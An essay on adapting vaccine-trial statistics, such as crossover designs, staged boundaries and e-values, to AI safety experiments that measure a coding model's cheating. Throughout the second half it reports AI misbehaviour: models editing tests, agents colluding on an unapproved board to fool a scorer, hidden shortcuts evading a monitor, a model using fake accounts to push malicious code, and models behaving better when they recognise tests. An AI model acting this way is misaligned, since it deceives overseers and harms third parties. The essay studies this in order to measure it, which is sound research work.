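A company can give everyone the vaccine and still learn something about how long protection lasts. In *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover in COVID-19 Vaccine Efficacy*, Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020) proposed giving placebo recipients the vaccine and vaccine recipients a placebo, without anyone learning the order. The trial then compares people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. If the early group starts to have more cases than the late group, protection is fading.

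The method can also estimate efficacy against a placebo group that no longer exists. Suppose the first period has 25 cases in the vaccine arm and 125 in the placebo arm, a rate ratio (RR₁) of 0.20 and a VE of 80%. After the crossover, the early group has 41 cases and the late group has 39. If the vaccine protects newly vaccinated people as well as it did in the first period, those 39 cases are a fifth of what a placebo group would have had. The missing placebo group would therefore have had 195 cases. The VE of the early vaccination in the second period is then

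VE₂ = 1 − RR₁ × RR₂ = 1 − (25/125) × (41/39) ≈ 79%

so the vaccine has lost almost none of its effect. If the second period had instead produced 53 cases in the early group and 9 in the late group, the inferred placebo count would be 45 and the VE would be −18%, which would suggest that the vaccine had become harmful. It doesn't matter whether the epidemic grows or shrinks between periods, because that affects both groups alike.

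The estimate is less precise than one from a real placebo group because it includes chance variation from both periods. In the first example, the 95% interval for VE runs from about 61% to 89%. With 195 actual placebo cases, it would run from about 71% to 85%.

However, researchers can detect waning just by comparing the early and late groups directly. Follmann and colleagues considered a vaccine whose efficacy falls from 90% to 75%. If a placebo group would have had 200 cases in each period, the crossover design detects the fall 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a trial that keeps its placebo group. If the placebo group would have had only 100 cases in the second period, those figures drop to 69% and 81%. The crossover design is also much worse at detecting whether a vaccine has started to make the disease more likely.

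The main added assumption is that newly vaccinated people get the same benefit in both periods. A new variant can make this false. According to the review, two Pfizer doses were 88% effective against the Delta variant, which spread in 2021. Suppose the first-period VE was 95%, and the early group's protection against Delta had since fallen to 70%. For every 100 cases in a placebo group, the early group would have 30 and the late group 12. The formula would give a VE of 87.5% for the early group instead of 70%. The direct comparison, 30 cases against 12, would still correctly show that protection had faded.

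The groups also have to stay comparable. Before the crossover, more vulnerable people fall ill in the placebo arm than in the vaccine arm, so the late group starts the second period slightly healthier. This can make the early group's protection appear to wane. The bias is small when only a few per cent of participants have been infected. Unblinding is a bigger danger, because people who learn that they have been protected for months may stop wearing masks sooner than people who have just had their first dose.

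The paper's authors included statisticians from Moderna, AstraZeneca, Janssen and Novavax. The paper appeared on 14 December 2020, the day the US public began to receive Pfizer's vaccine. Novavax later kept participants blinded during the crossover in its US trial, but Pfizer's participants found out which injection they had received.

### Two trials that came too late

In March 2021, researchers started a US trial, CoVPN 3006, to measure how well Moderna's vaccine prevented infection, which the first trials had not measured. They randomly assigned university students to be vaccinated either immediately or four months later, and asked them all to swab their noses daily. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* (Stephenson, Marcelin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial collected only 214 of the 2,565 person-years of follow-up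 its design required.

By May 2021, every US adult could get a vaccine. The researchers raised the age limit from 26 to 29 and stopped requiring participants to be students, but they still struggled to find unvaccinated volunteers. In the comparison group, 58% got vaccinated outside the trial, and the median follow-up was 44 days, compared with 105 in the immediate group. The researchers ended the trial early, in November.

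Stephenson and colleagues collected more than 122,000 swabs, but their estimate of VE against infection was 52.6%, with an interval from −14.1% to 80.3%. They conclude that vaccination reduced infections, which is probably true given the other evidence, but their interval includes zero.

The trial also showed how observational studies can overstate a vaccine's effectiveness. A separate group of young adults who had declined vaccination caught the virus at 1.8 times the rate of the comparison group, even though the analysis counted only unvaccinated time in both. If researchers had compared vaccinated people with the decliners instead, a vaccine with a true VE of 52.6% would have appeared about 74% effective.

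Pfizer and BioNTech had a different recruitment problem five years later. In 2025, the FDA began asking for large placebo-controlled trials of COVID-19 vaccines in healthy adults aged 50 to 64. BioPharma Dive reports that regulators do not usually ask for a placebo group when an effective vaccine exists, and that the companies planned to enrol about 25,500 people in a US trial. Pfizer closed enrolment on 6 March 2026 and told investigators it would stop monitoring participants for COVID-19 after 3 April. The companies said they were stopping because recruitment was too slow to produce useful data, not because of safety concerns.

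Pfizer's trial excluded people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. An executive at a firm involved in the trial told Reuters that more than 80% of willing volunteers failed the initial screening, the Cyprus Mail reports. At that rate, Pfizer would have had to screen over 127,000 people to fill the trial. The COVID-19 season had also been slow, so the trial would have recorded fewer cases per participant than in 2020. Moderna was still running a similar trial in April 2026, with a target of 30,000 people and an expected finish in June 2027. Staff at four of its sites said it was also having trouble recruiting.

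## How would a staged evaluation plan work for an AI safety experiment?

Suppose that when users ask a company's coding model to fix a program that fails its tests, the model occasionally edits the tests instead. Researchers hope a new training method will make this rarer, and they could test the method with almost the same plan that Pfizer used for its vaccine.

The researchers would train two copies of the model. The treated copy gets the new method, while the untreated copy gets the same amount of ordinary training, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference between them. An episode is one attempt by one copy at one task. The researchers randomly assign each task to one of the copies and never use a task twice.

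| Vaccine trial | AI experiment |
|---|---|
| Participant | Episode |
| Vaccine and placebo | New training method and ordinary training |
| Confirmed case | Confirmed incident of cheating |
| Swab and laboratory test | Automated monitor, then human graders |
| Vaccine efficacy (VE) | Reduction in the cheating rate |
| Data monitoring committee | Someone outside the team who sees results by arm |
| Safety follow-up | Check that the model still completes tasks |

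Before the first episode, the team writes down what counts as cheating, such as editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. An automated monitor reads every transcript and flags suspicious ones. Two people then read the flagged transcripts in random order, without knowing which copy wrote them, and an incident counts only if both agree.

Someone outside the team keeps the list of which copy produced each episode, and the team sees only the total number of incidents. If the researchers knew that the treated copy was doing badly, they might look for a bug in its setup to justify rerunning its episodes.

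The team sets the null value at a 30% reduction, because a smaller reduction wouldn't justify the cost of the training. The plan also needs a check on usefulness, since a model that gives up on every task never cheats. It could require evidence that the treated copy's completion rate is no more than two percentage points below the untreated copy's. Like Janssen's extra conditions, this requirement can only lower the chance of a false success.

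The plan compares two particular copies, so the researchers would need to train several copies in each arm to make a general claim about the method.

### The numbers with Pfizer's boundaries

If the reduction is *R*, the probability that an incident comes from the treated copy is (1 − *R*) ÷ (2 − *R*), the same formula as for vaccine cases. In a vaccine trial, the formula relies on the disease being rare, but here it holds at any cheating rate because the team assigns each episode to a copy by a separate random draw. It still assumes that episodes are independent. The team can therefore use Pfizer's limits unchanged.

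Suppose the untreated copy cheats in 1% of episodes and the treated copy in 0.4%, a 60% reduction. If episodes are split evenly between the two copies, 0.7% of them produce an incident on average, so 32 incidents would take 32 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 4,600 episodes.

| Incidents | Expected episodes | Success if the treated copy has at most | Futility if it has at least | Chance of success by this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
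| 32 | 4,600 | 6 | 15 | 15% |
| 62 | 8,900 | 15 | 26 | 31% |
| 92 | 13,100 | 25 | 35 | 48% |
| 120 | 17,100 | 35 | none | 64% |
| 164 | 23,400 | 53 | none | 87% |

Suppose the outsider finds 9 treated and 23 untreated incidents at the first look. That is a 61% reduction, but 9 is above the limit of 6, so the experiment continues. At 62 incidents, the split is 15 treated to 47 untreated, which meets the limit. The outsider reports a success after roughly 8,900 episodes. The estimated reduction is 68%, which is probably too high because the experiment stopped on a good result. The team can get a better estimate by continuing to 164 incidents, as Pfizer did.

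The completion check may take longer. If the copies complete about half their tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates extends about 2.9 points either way after 4,600 episodes, which is too wide to rule out a loss of two points. After 23,400 episodes, it extends about 1.3 points either way. A very effective method could pass the cheating check at the first look and still have to wait for the completion check, much as the vaccines had to wait for two months of follow-up.

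### When is stopping early worth the trouble?

At a 60% reduction in incidents, Pfizer's plan stops after an average of about 103 incidents, or 14,700 episodes. This saves about 8,700 episodes compared with a single test at 164 incidents. If an episode costs five cents, the saving is $435, which hardly pays for the time it takes to arrange the interim analyses. If an episode is a long task that costs $2, the saving is about $17,400.

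Human grading may cost more than computing. If the monitor flags 3% of transcripts and two graders each spend 15 minutes on every flagged transcript, the full experiment takes about 350 hours of grading, while a staged one takes about 220 hours on average.

The futility rule may be the most useful part of the plan. If the new method does nothing, both copies cheat in 1% of episodes, and the first look, at 32 incidents, comes after about 3,200 episodes. There is a 70% chance that the treated copy caused at least 15 of those incidents, in which case the team can drop the method and try another.

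A vaccine trial has to wait for people to fall ill, but a company with enough computers can run all 23,400 episodes overnight. If grading is also automatic, a fixed sample is simpler. It also has slightly more power (90% instead of 87%), avoids the bias from stopping early, and leaves more data for checking completion rates. I would stage the experiment only if episodes are slow or expensive, if people have to grade them, or if several methods have to share the same budget.

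### Testing by betting

Pfizer's plan allows five looks at the data, but with an anytime-valid test, the outsider can look after every incident and stop at any point. The usual tool is an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains through gambling. Someone bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true, and the e-value is the money they end up with.

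For the cheating experiment, the bettor's score can be the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, with the same hypotheses as before (a 60% reduction against 30%). The score starts at 1. Each untreated incident multiplies it by 1.214, and each treated one by 0.694.

| Incident | Came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated | 1.21 |
| 2 | Untreated | 1.47 |
| 3 | Treated | 1.02 |
| 4 | Untreated | 1.24 |
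| 5 | Untreated | 1.51 |

If the true reduction is 30%, the average multiplier is 10/17 × 1.214 + 7/17 × 0.694 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. If the reduction is smaller, the bettor loses on average. The outsider declares success when the score reaches 1/α, which is 40 for a type I error rate α of 2.5%. A player who starts a fair game with 1 and leaves on reaching 40 can't succeed more than one time in 40, because otherwise the player would finish with more than 1 on average.

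Under the general rule in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026), a score can use any non-negative multipliers whose expected value, given the earlier data, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, as they are here, the result is Wald's test without its lower threshold.

A split of 15 to 47, which was enough to pass Pfizer's second interim analysis, gives a score of 38, just short of 40. One more incident in the untreated group would raise the score to 46.

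| Method | Treated incidents allowed at 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 | Power by 164 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Single test | 54, at 164 only | 90% |
| Pfizer's five looks | 6, 15, 25, 35, 53 | 87% |
| Betting score | 4, 14, 25, 35, 50 | roughly 80% |

The betting score gives up some power in exchange for flexibility. Suppose it is 12 after 164 incidents. The team can continue the experiment, or another laboratory can, and the score needs to grow only by another factor of 3.3 to reach the threshold. Brannath and Fischer show that conventional adaptive designs and e-value tests are formally equivalent, and that a conventional test amounts to a bet that ends at either 1/α or zero. Because the whole bet is placed on the planned final analysis, the conventional test has more power there, but if it fails, the score is zero and later data cannot raise it.

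A bet aimed at the wrong reduction can shrink the score even when the method beats the null value. For example, a score aimed at a 60% reduction tends to shrink if the true reduction is 40%. The bettor can avoid this by using past incidents to choose each bet, as long as they choose it before the next result comes in.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a much larger loss of power. In their example, a fixed test had 90% power and an e-value test had 44%. They say e-value tests often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test. Their example seems to be a hard case for e-values, because a bet aimed exactly at the true effect would have had roughly 80% power in the same example, but researchers don't know the true effect in advance.

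Holmes and Walker propose a different anytime-valid test. At each point, they calculate the probability that the planned final test would succeed if the null hypothesis were true for all the remaining data. They stop when that probability passes a threshold, which they set by simulation. In their example, this test had 91% power, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's. When the effect is real, the test typically saves 20% to 25% of the sample. Unlike a betting score, it requires researchers to choose a maximum sample size in advance, but this is a minor drawback for the cheating experiment, which has a natural maximum.

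### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several papers in 2026 applied these methods to AI models, mostly by replaying existing results. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's method on recorded results from 206 models that process both images and text. Their benchmark was a fixed set of about 14,400 test questions. They added questions in batches of 100 and stopped once the result was good enough for the purpose.

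| Purpose | Share of the benchmark used |
|---|---|
| Estimate a score to within 3 points | 15% |
| Estimate a score to within 2.5 points | 20% |
| Estimate a score to within 2 points | 30% |
| Rank five similar models, treating gaps under 2 points as ties | 60% |
| Show that a new model is at least 2 points better, or give up | 63% |

The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than two points, but it typically needed the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2 points.

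The savings in the first three rows come mainly from accepting a less precise answer. A fixed sample of a fifth of the questions would have been about as precise as the 2.5-point rule. The sequential method helps because nobody has to guess the right sample size for each model beforehand. Arviv and colleagues note that a fixed sample gives more reliability per question. They did not correct for comparing many pairs of models.

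A team running the cheating experiment can probably draw its tasks at random, because trying to pick the most informative ones may not help much. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' answers to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. They built confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often a researcher checks them. On some of their synthetic data sets, picking questions at random did better than the adaptive rules.

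The team might also want to know whether the method works for each type of task. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates how much more data these separate guarantees require. With *J* equally common types, equal variances and one interval for each type, the overall interval is at least √*J* times as wide as a single pooled one, so reaching the same precision takes at least *J* times as much data. For ten types of task, the 23,400 episodes would become at least 234,000. Making one pooled claim and treating differences between types as exploratory would require fewer episodes.

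An auditor looking for a weakness can choose each case based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) run two betting scores. One measures evidence that the system performs below a set standard on some sizeable group of cases, and the other measures evidence that the auditor's strategy won't find such a group. They liken the two scores to the efficacy and futility boundaries in a clinical trial.

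One test of this approach used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and in some experiments about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. A pass depends on how good the auditor is, though, and auditors that followed a preset sampling plan often passed systems with real faults.

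A company may care more about the absolute rate of cheating than about the reduction. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes an anytime-valid check of whether a model breaks a rule more often than a set limit allows. The check returns "feasible", "infeasible" or "undecided", and the system withholds its answer in the last two cases.

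The interval Mohandas uses requires far more episodes than necessary when violations are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% would take about 32,000 episodes, even if none contained a violation. A betting score designed for a true rate of 0.4% would need 496 clean episodes. A fixed test would need 299, but a single violation would make it fail.

Evaluators also stop early for reasons unrelated to the results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read stock-price charts, uses e-values partly because runs often end when the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model. Questions from the same episode are related, so each bet in the e-value calculation is on the result of a whole episode.

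### A pilot, then fresh scenarios

Before the main experiment, the team has to choose a version of the training method, a set of tasks and a grader, which it can do in a pilot. As with Pfizer's phase 1, the choice can't raise the type I error rate if the final test leaves out the pilot data.

Suppose the team's pilot tries four versions of the method on 1,000 episodes each, and every version reduces cheating from 1% to 0.7%. Each version will produce about seven incidents on average, but the one with the fewest will average only 4.4 by chance, which looks like a 56% reduction instead of 30%. The main experiment should therefore use new tasks and exclude the pilot's incidents from its count. New tasks usually cost far less than new volunteers, so there is little reason to pool the data and correct for having picked the best-looking version.

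Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem in benchmarks, where developers often try many prompts (the instructions given to a model) and report the highest score. They did this with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two automatic search methods and four search budgets. The winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. In 67 of 176 comparisons, using that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether the search had beaten the default prompt.

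Those figures probably overstate the effect of luck. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights (a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight), so part of the gap exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include such differences between reporting rules. They also repeatedly picked a winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's original score, and this difference is a better guide to how much of the original score was luck.

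Their own method freezes the shortlist of prompts after the search and evaluates it on separate questions. It repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. For the cheating experiment, picking one version and testing it on new tasks is simpler.

Using fresh tasks in the main experiment corrects for luck but not for a biased grader. If the treated copy has learned to cheat in ways that the grader misses, the grader will miss that cheating in the main experiment too. The team should choose the grader that agrees best with careful human readers on transcripts from both copies, not the one that shows the largest reduction.

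The team can also use the pilot to estimate how long the main experiment will take. If the untreated copy cheats in only 0.1% of episodes and the treatment reduces cheating by 60%, the team will need about 234,000 episodes to observe 164 incidents. It might switch to more tempting tasks, just as vaccine developers looked for places with many infections. If the untreated copy cheated in 10% of episodes on those tasks, the team would need only about 2,300 episodes, but the result might not apply to ordinary tasks.

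*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for fixing such choices in advance. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the template, researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for handling refusals and a history of the pilot, including how many prompts and models they tried. They can use a staged design if they write down the rules for changing the experiment beforehand. One such rule could be to give a model a longer context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right.

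Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher who reported only a few combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. This is a reply to some economists who see little point in preregistering such experiments. I find the reply convincing for published claims, because although anyone can afford to rerun the published version, doing so doesn't reveal the versions that failed.

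### Who has done this?

Few AI safety experiments seem to have used even part of such a plan, and I know of none with preset success and futility boundaries. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) comes fairly close to a pilot followed by a confirmatory stage. Across four studies, it tested safety instructions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages. The first study was exploratory and not preregistered. The second had an exploratory stage, then a preregistration, then a confirmatory stage. The third was preregistered before data collection. The fourth was also preregistered, but its preregistration needed two documented updates because the models had changed, a kind of mid-trial change that vaccine developers did not face.

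Studies of people using AI have borrowed more from medicine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a preregistered randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, of the public using language models as medical assistants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used an event count to decide when to stop each participant's block of puzzles, rather than the whole study. A block had up to eight puzzles and ended early once the participant had disagreed with the AI four times. This limited fatigue and still gave the researchers enough disagreements to study.

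Common standards are only starting to appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without AI. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. If the cheating experiment used that threshold, a single two-sided test would need about 262 incidents (37,400 episodes) instead of 164.

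*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most like a vaccine trial. It tested whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers randomised 153 people in a single batch, 77 to language models plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, and followed them for eight weeks. They preregistered the trial, kept investigators blinded and registered the statistical analysis plan before unblinding.

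The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group and five in the internet group did this, so there was no sign of a benefit. The language-model group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues labelled that analysis post hoc, so readers can give it less weight than the planned test.

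The trial had the same problem as a vaccine trial with too few cases. There were only nine successes, so the result would have been significant only if at least eight were in the language-model group. If language models had doubled the chance of success, a split that lopsided would have occurred only about 14% of the time. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% with 80% power would have required roughly 600 people. A small pilot could have shown how rarely novices finish all three tasks, and the investigators could then have chosen an easier primary endpoint before the main trial.

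## Where do AI safety experiments break the assumptions behind vaccine trials?

The team could use Pfizer's boundaries in the cheating experiment because it had designed the experiment to fit them. It used no task twice, people checked what the monitor flagged, and the claimed benefit could be measured by counting incidents. Many AI safety experiments lack at least one of these features, and the same boundaries can then produce false successes far more than 2.5% of the time.

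### Are the runs independent?

Pfizer's test assumed that each case was independent of the others. That was nearly right, because few of the 44,000 participants could have infected one another. AI researchers often run a model many times on a small set of scenarios, and runs on the same scenario tend to turn out alike, because some scenarios offer an easy way to cheat and others don't.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if the model cheats equally often on every scenario, and 1 if it always cheats on some and never on the rest. With *m* runs on each scenario, the variance of the overall cheating rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

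design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose researchers spread 1,000 runs evenly over 25 scenarios, or 40 per scenario (*m* = 40), and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the runs carry as much information as 1,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 114 independent ones. A ρ of 0.2 is not extreme. A model that cheats in 28% of its runs on nine of the scenarios, and never on the other 16, has about that value. If every vaccine volunteer had enrolled with a partner, and ρ between partners had also been 0.2, the design effect would have been only 1.2.

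If the researchers gave half the scenarios to each copy of the model and analysed the runs as independent, their standard error would be too small by a factor of about three. A test designed for a type I error rate of 2.5% would then have a rate of about 25%. More runs on the same scenarios hardly help, as the table shows for a ρ of 0.2.

| Scenarios | Runs on each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
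|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 114 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 124 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 833 |

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating test of this size. A model's score is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

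That is plenty to separate Opus 5.5 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, but barely enough to separate it from the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8%. With 140 runs' worth of information on each model, the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the two scenario by scenario might be more precise, because both models faced the same scenarios.

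The cheating experiment could use the same approach if new tasks were scarce. Both copies would attempt every scenario, and the researchers would analyse the 25 differences between the copies instead of the 1,000 runs. Taking differences cancels out how tempting each scenario is. Sequential methods don't solve the problem by themselves. The method that Arviv and colleagues used on benchmarks assumes independent observations, and the betting score is valid only if its odds remain fair given all the earlier results.

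Runs can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity benchmark. They were looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat "rejected" did not contain it, since most agents copied it anyway.

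When agents can communicate, researchers should randomise whole networks and count each one as a single unit. Even if the correlation between outcomes within a network (ρ) is 0.1, a network of 256 agents provides only as much information as about ten independent agents.

Finally, all the episodes in one arm may come from a single trained copy. Suppose the method reduces cheating by 30% on average, which is the null value, but two training runs of the same method typically differ by about 20% in how often their copies cheat. The method would then wrongly pass a test on 164 incidents from one copy per arm about 17% of the time. Reducing this error rate would require more trained copies. Extra episodes would increase it, because they would measure the same two copies more precisely.

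### Can the treatment change what the graders see?

If a laboratory test misses a third of infections in both arms, the estimated vaccine efficacy doesn't change, because the missing third cancels out of the ratio of infection rates. The trials depended on the test working about equally well on vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which it roughly did.

Automated monitors for AI cheating also miss cases. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its monitor's figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat its tool found, but still warns of false negatives. These misses do little harm to a comparison if they are equally common in both arms, but a safety treatment can make them more common in one arm than the other.

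*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the same shift happened in the cheating experiment, and the monitor caught only cheating that the model discussed. It would catch 88.8% of the untreated copy's incidents and 63.6% of the treated copy's. A method with a true reduction of exactly 30% would then appear to have a rate ratio of

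0.70 × 63.6 ÷ 88.8 ≈ 0.50

or a reduction of 50%. By the figures in Pfizer's plan, a result like that passes 44% of the time. The boundaries would be unchanged, but the type I error rate would have risen from 2.1% to 44%.

Prompts can also change the type of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Checking only for web searches would therefore have made the prompt look more effective than it was. Four models cheated more under stricter prompts.

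Researchers can't rely on asking the model either. When AISI asked five leading models about their cheating after testing them, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A better endpoint doesn't depend on anything the model writes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This makes detection equally reliable in both arms, but only for the planted shortcuts. A treatment could teach a model to avoid those and find others.

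The researchers should therefore also have people read a random sample of *unflagged* transcripts from each arm. This takes a lot of reading when cheating is rare. If a copy cheats in 1% of episodes and the monitor misses a third of them, 1,000 unflagged transcripts will contain only about three missed incidents. Comparing the miss rates is more practical on tasks where both copies cheat often. The researchers should also keep the monitor that measures the final result out of training, so that training can't teach the model to evade it.

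### What if the model recognises the test?

Vaccine volunteers knew they were in a trial, and some may have been more careful as a result. Blinding kept this from biasing the comparison, because people in both arms had the same reason to be careful. Blinding the graders in an AI experiment does not prevent the equivalent bias, because the treatment itself may change how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

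Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test. The untreated copy recognises 20% of tests and the treated copy 50%, and the two cheat equally often the rest of the time, including in real use. The treated copy's measured cheating rate will be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, of the untreated copy's. The treatment will appear to reduce cheating by 37.5%, although it has not reduced cheating in real use.

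A 2026 dispute shows how hard this is to rule out. In a hacking challenge, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

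Newer models behaved better in such tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. More runs of the same test could not settle this, because either cause would produce a low count of bad behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

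Discarding the runs in which a model mentions that it may be in a test can introduce a new bias, because the treatment may affect which runs those are. For the same reason, a vaccine trial should not exclude people because of something that happened after their injection. Discarding these runs also leaves in any runs where the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

Researchers would do better to build tests from real tasks, with the same files, tools and instructions that users supply. They can then check whether another model can tell the test transcripts from real ones. If it can't, that is some evidence that the tested model couldn't either. They should also compare the cheating rate in tests with the rate in monitored real use, where the model would be right to conclude that it was not being tested.

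### Will the result hold outside the test?

People outside the vaccine trials had immune systems much like the volunteers', so the early results applied well to them until protection faded and the virus changed. Training a model on one kind of case gives less assurance about how it will behave in other kinds.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several ways to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

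The direct training would have passed a staged trial that used only the matching test, and the result would have been statistically sound. The team could prevent this by adding a second endpoint to the plan, an audit written by people who have not seen the training data. They would test this endpoint only after success on the first, as Pfizer did with its second endpoint, so the type I error rate would not rise. They should also keep the audit private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items, so that it stays out of training data.

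Bad behaviour sometimes transfers easily from one problem to another. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of earlier work to copy from. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Testing agents only on the original problem would have missed this transfer.

A test may include every type of task but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a method reduces cheating on hard tasks from 10% to 2% but raises it on easy tasks from 0.5% to 0.6%. In a test with equal numbers of each, cheating falls by 75%. If 95% of real tasks are easy, cheating in real use falls by only 31%, barely above the null value.

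Hait recommends fixing the target mix before the experiment. Otherwise, the researchers could pick the mix that makes the method look best. The simplest design is to draw tasks in the target proportions. If the researchers want to oversample hard tasks, they can weight each result by its task type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test. Here the weights are 1.9 for easy tasks and 0.1 for hard ones.

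A new model may also replace the tested one within months. Gray Swan published reports, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, on five newly tested models. Pfizer's vaccine was the same product a year after its trial, so the result still applied to the vaccine people were getting. For AI, a cheap automated test that the developer can rerun on each new model is more useful than an elaborate one that it can afford only once. A team that wants its claim about a training method to last should try the method on several models, because success on one is weak evidence that it will work on the next.

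### How do you show that a rare harm is absent?

Vaccine developers had to prove a benefit, and random error in a small or careless trial usually made that harder. Many AI safety claims assert that a harm is absent. Researchers who test such a claim only by looking for a statistically significant increase in harm have the opposite incentive, because a smaller, noisier experiment is more likely to find nothing. For instance, the laboratory trial of language models and novices found no significant benefit from the models, but its pooled analysis was compatible with a 2.6-fold increase in success.

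The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis. The researchers state the highest rate of harm they would tolerate, assume that the true rate is at least that high, and claim safety only if the data contradict this. When they have observed no harm at all, the calculation is short. If harm occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

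so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why 24 vaccinated volunteers without a particular harm left open a true rate of about 12%.

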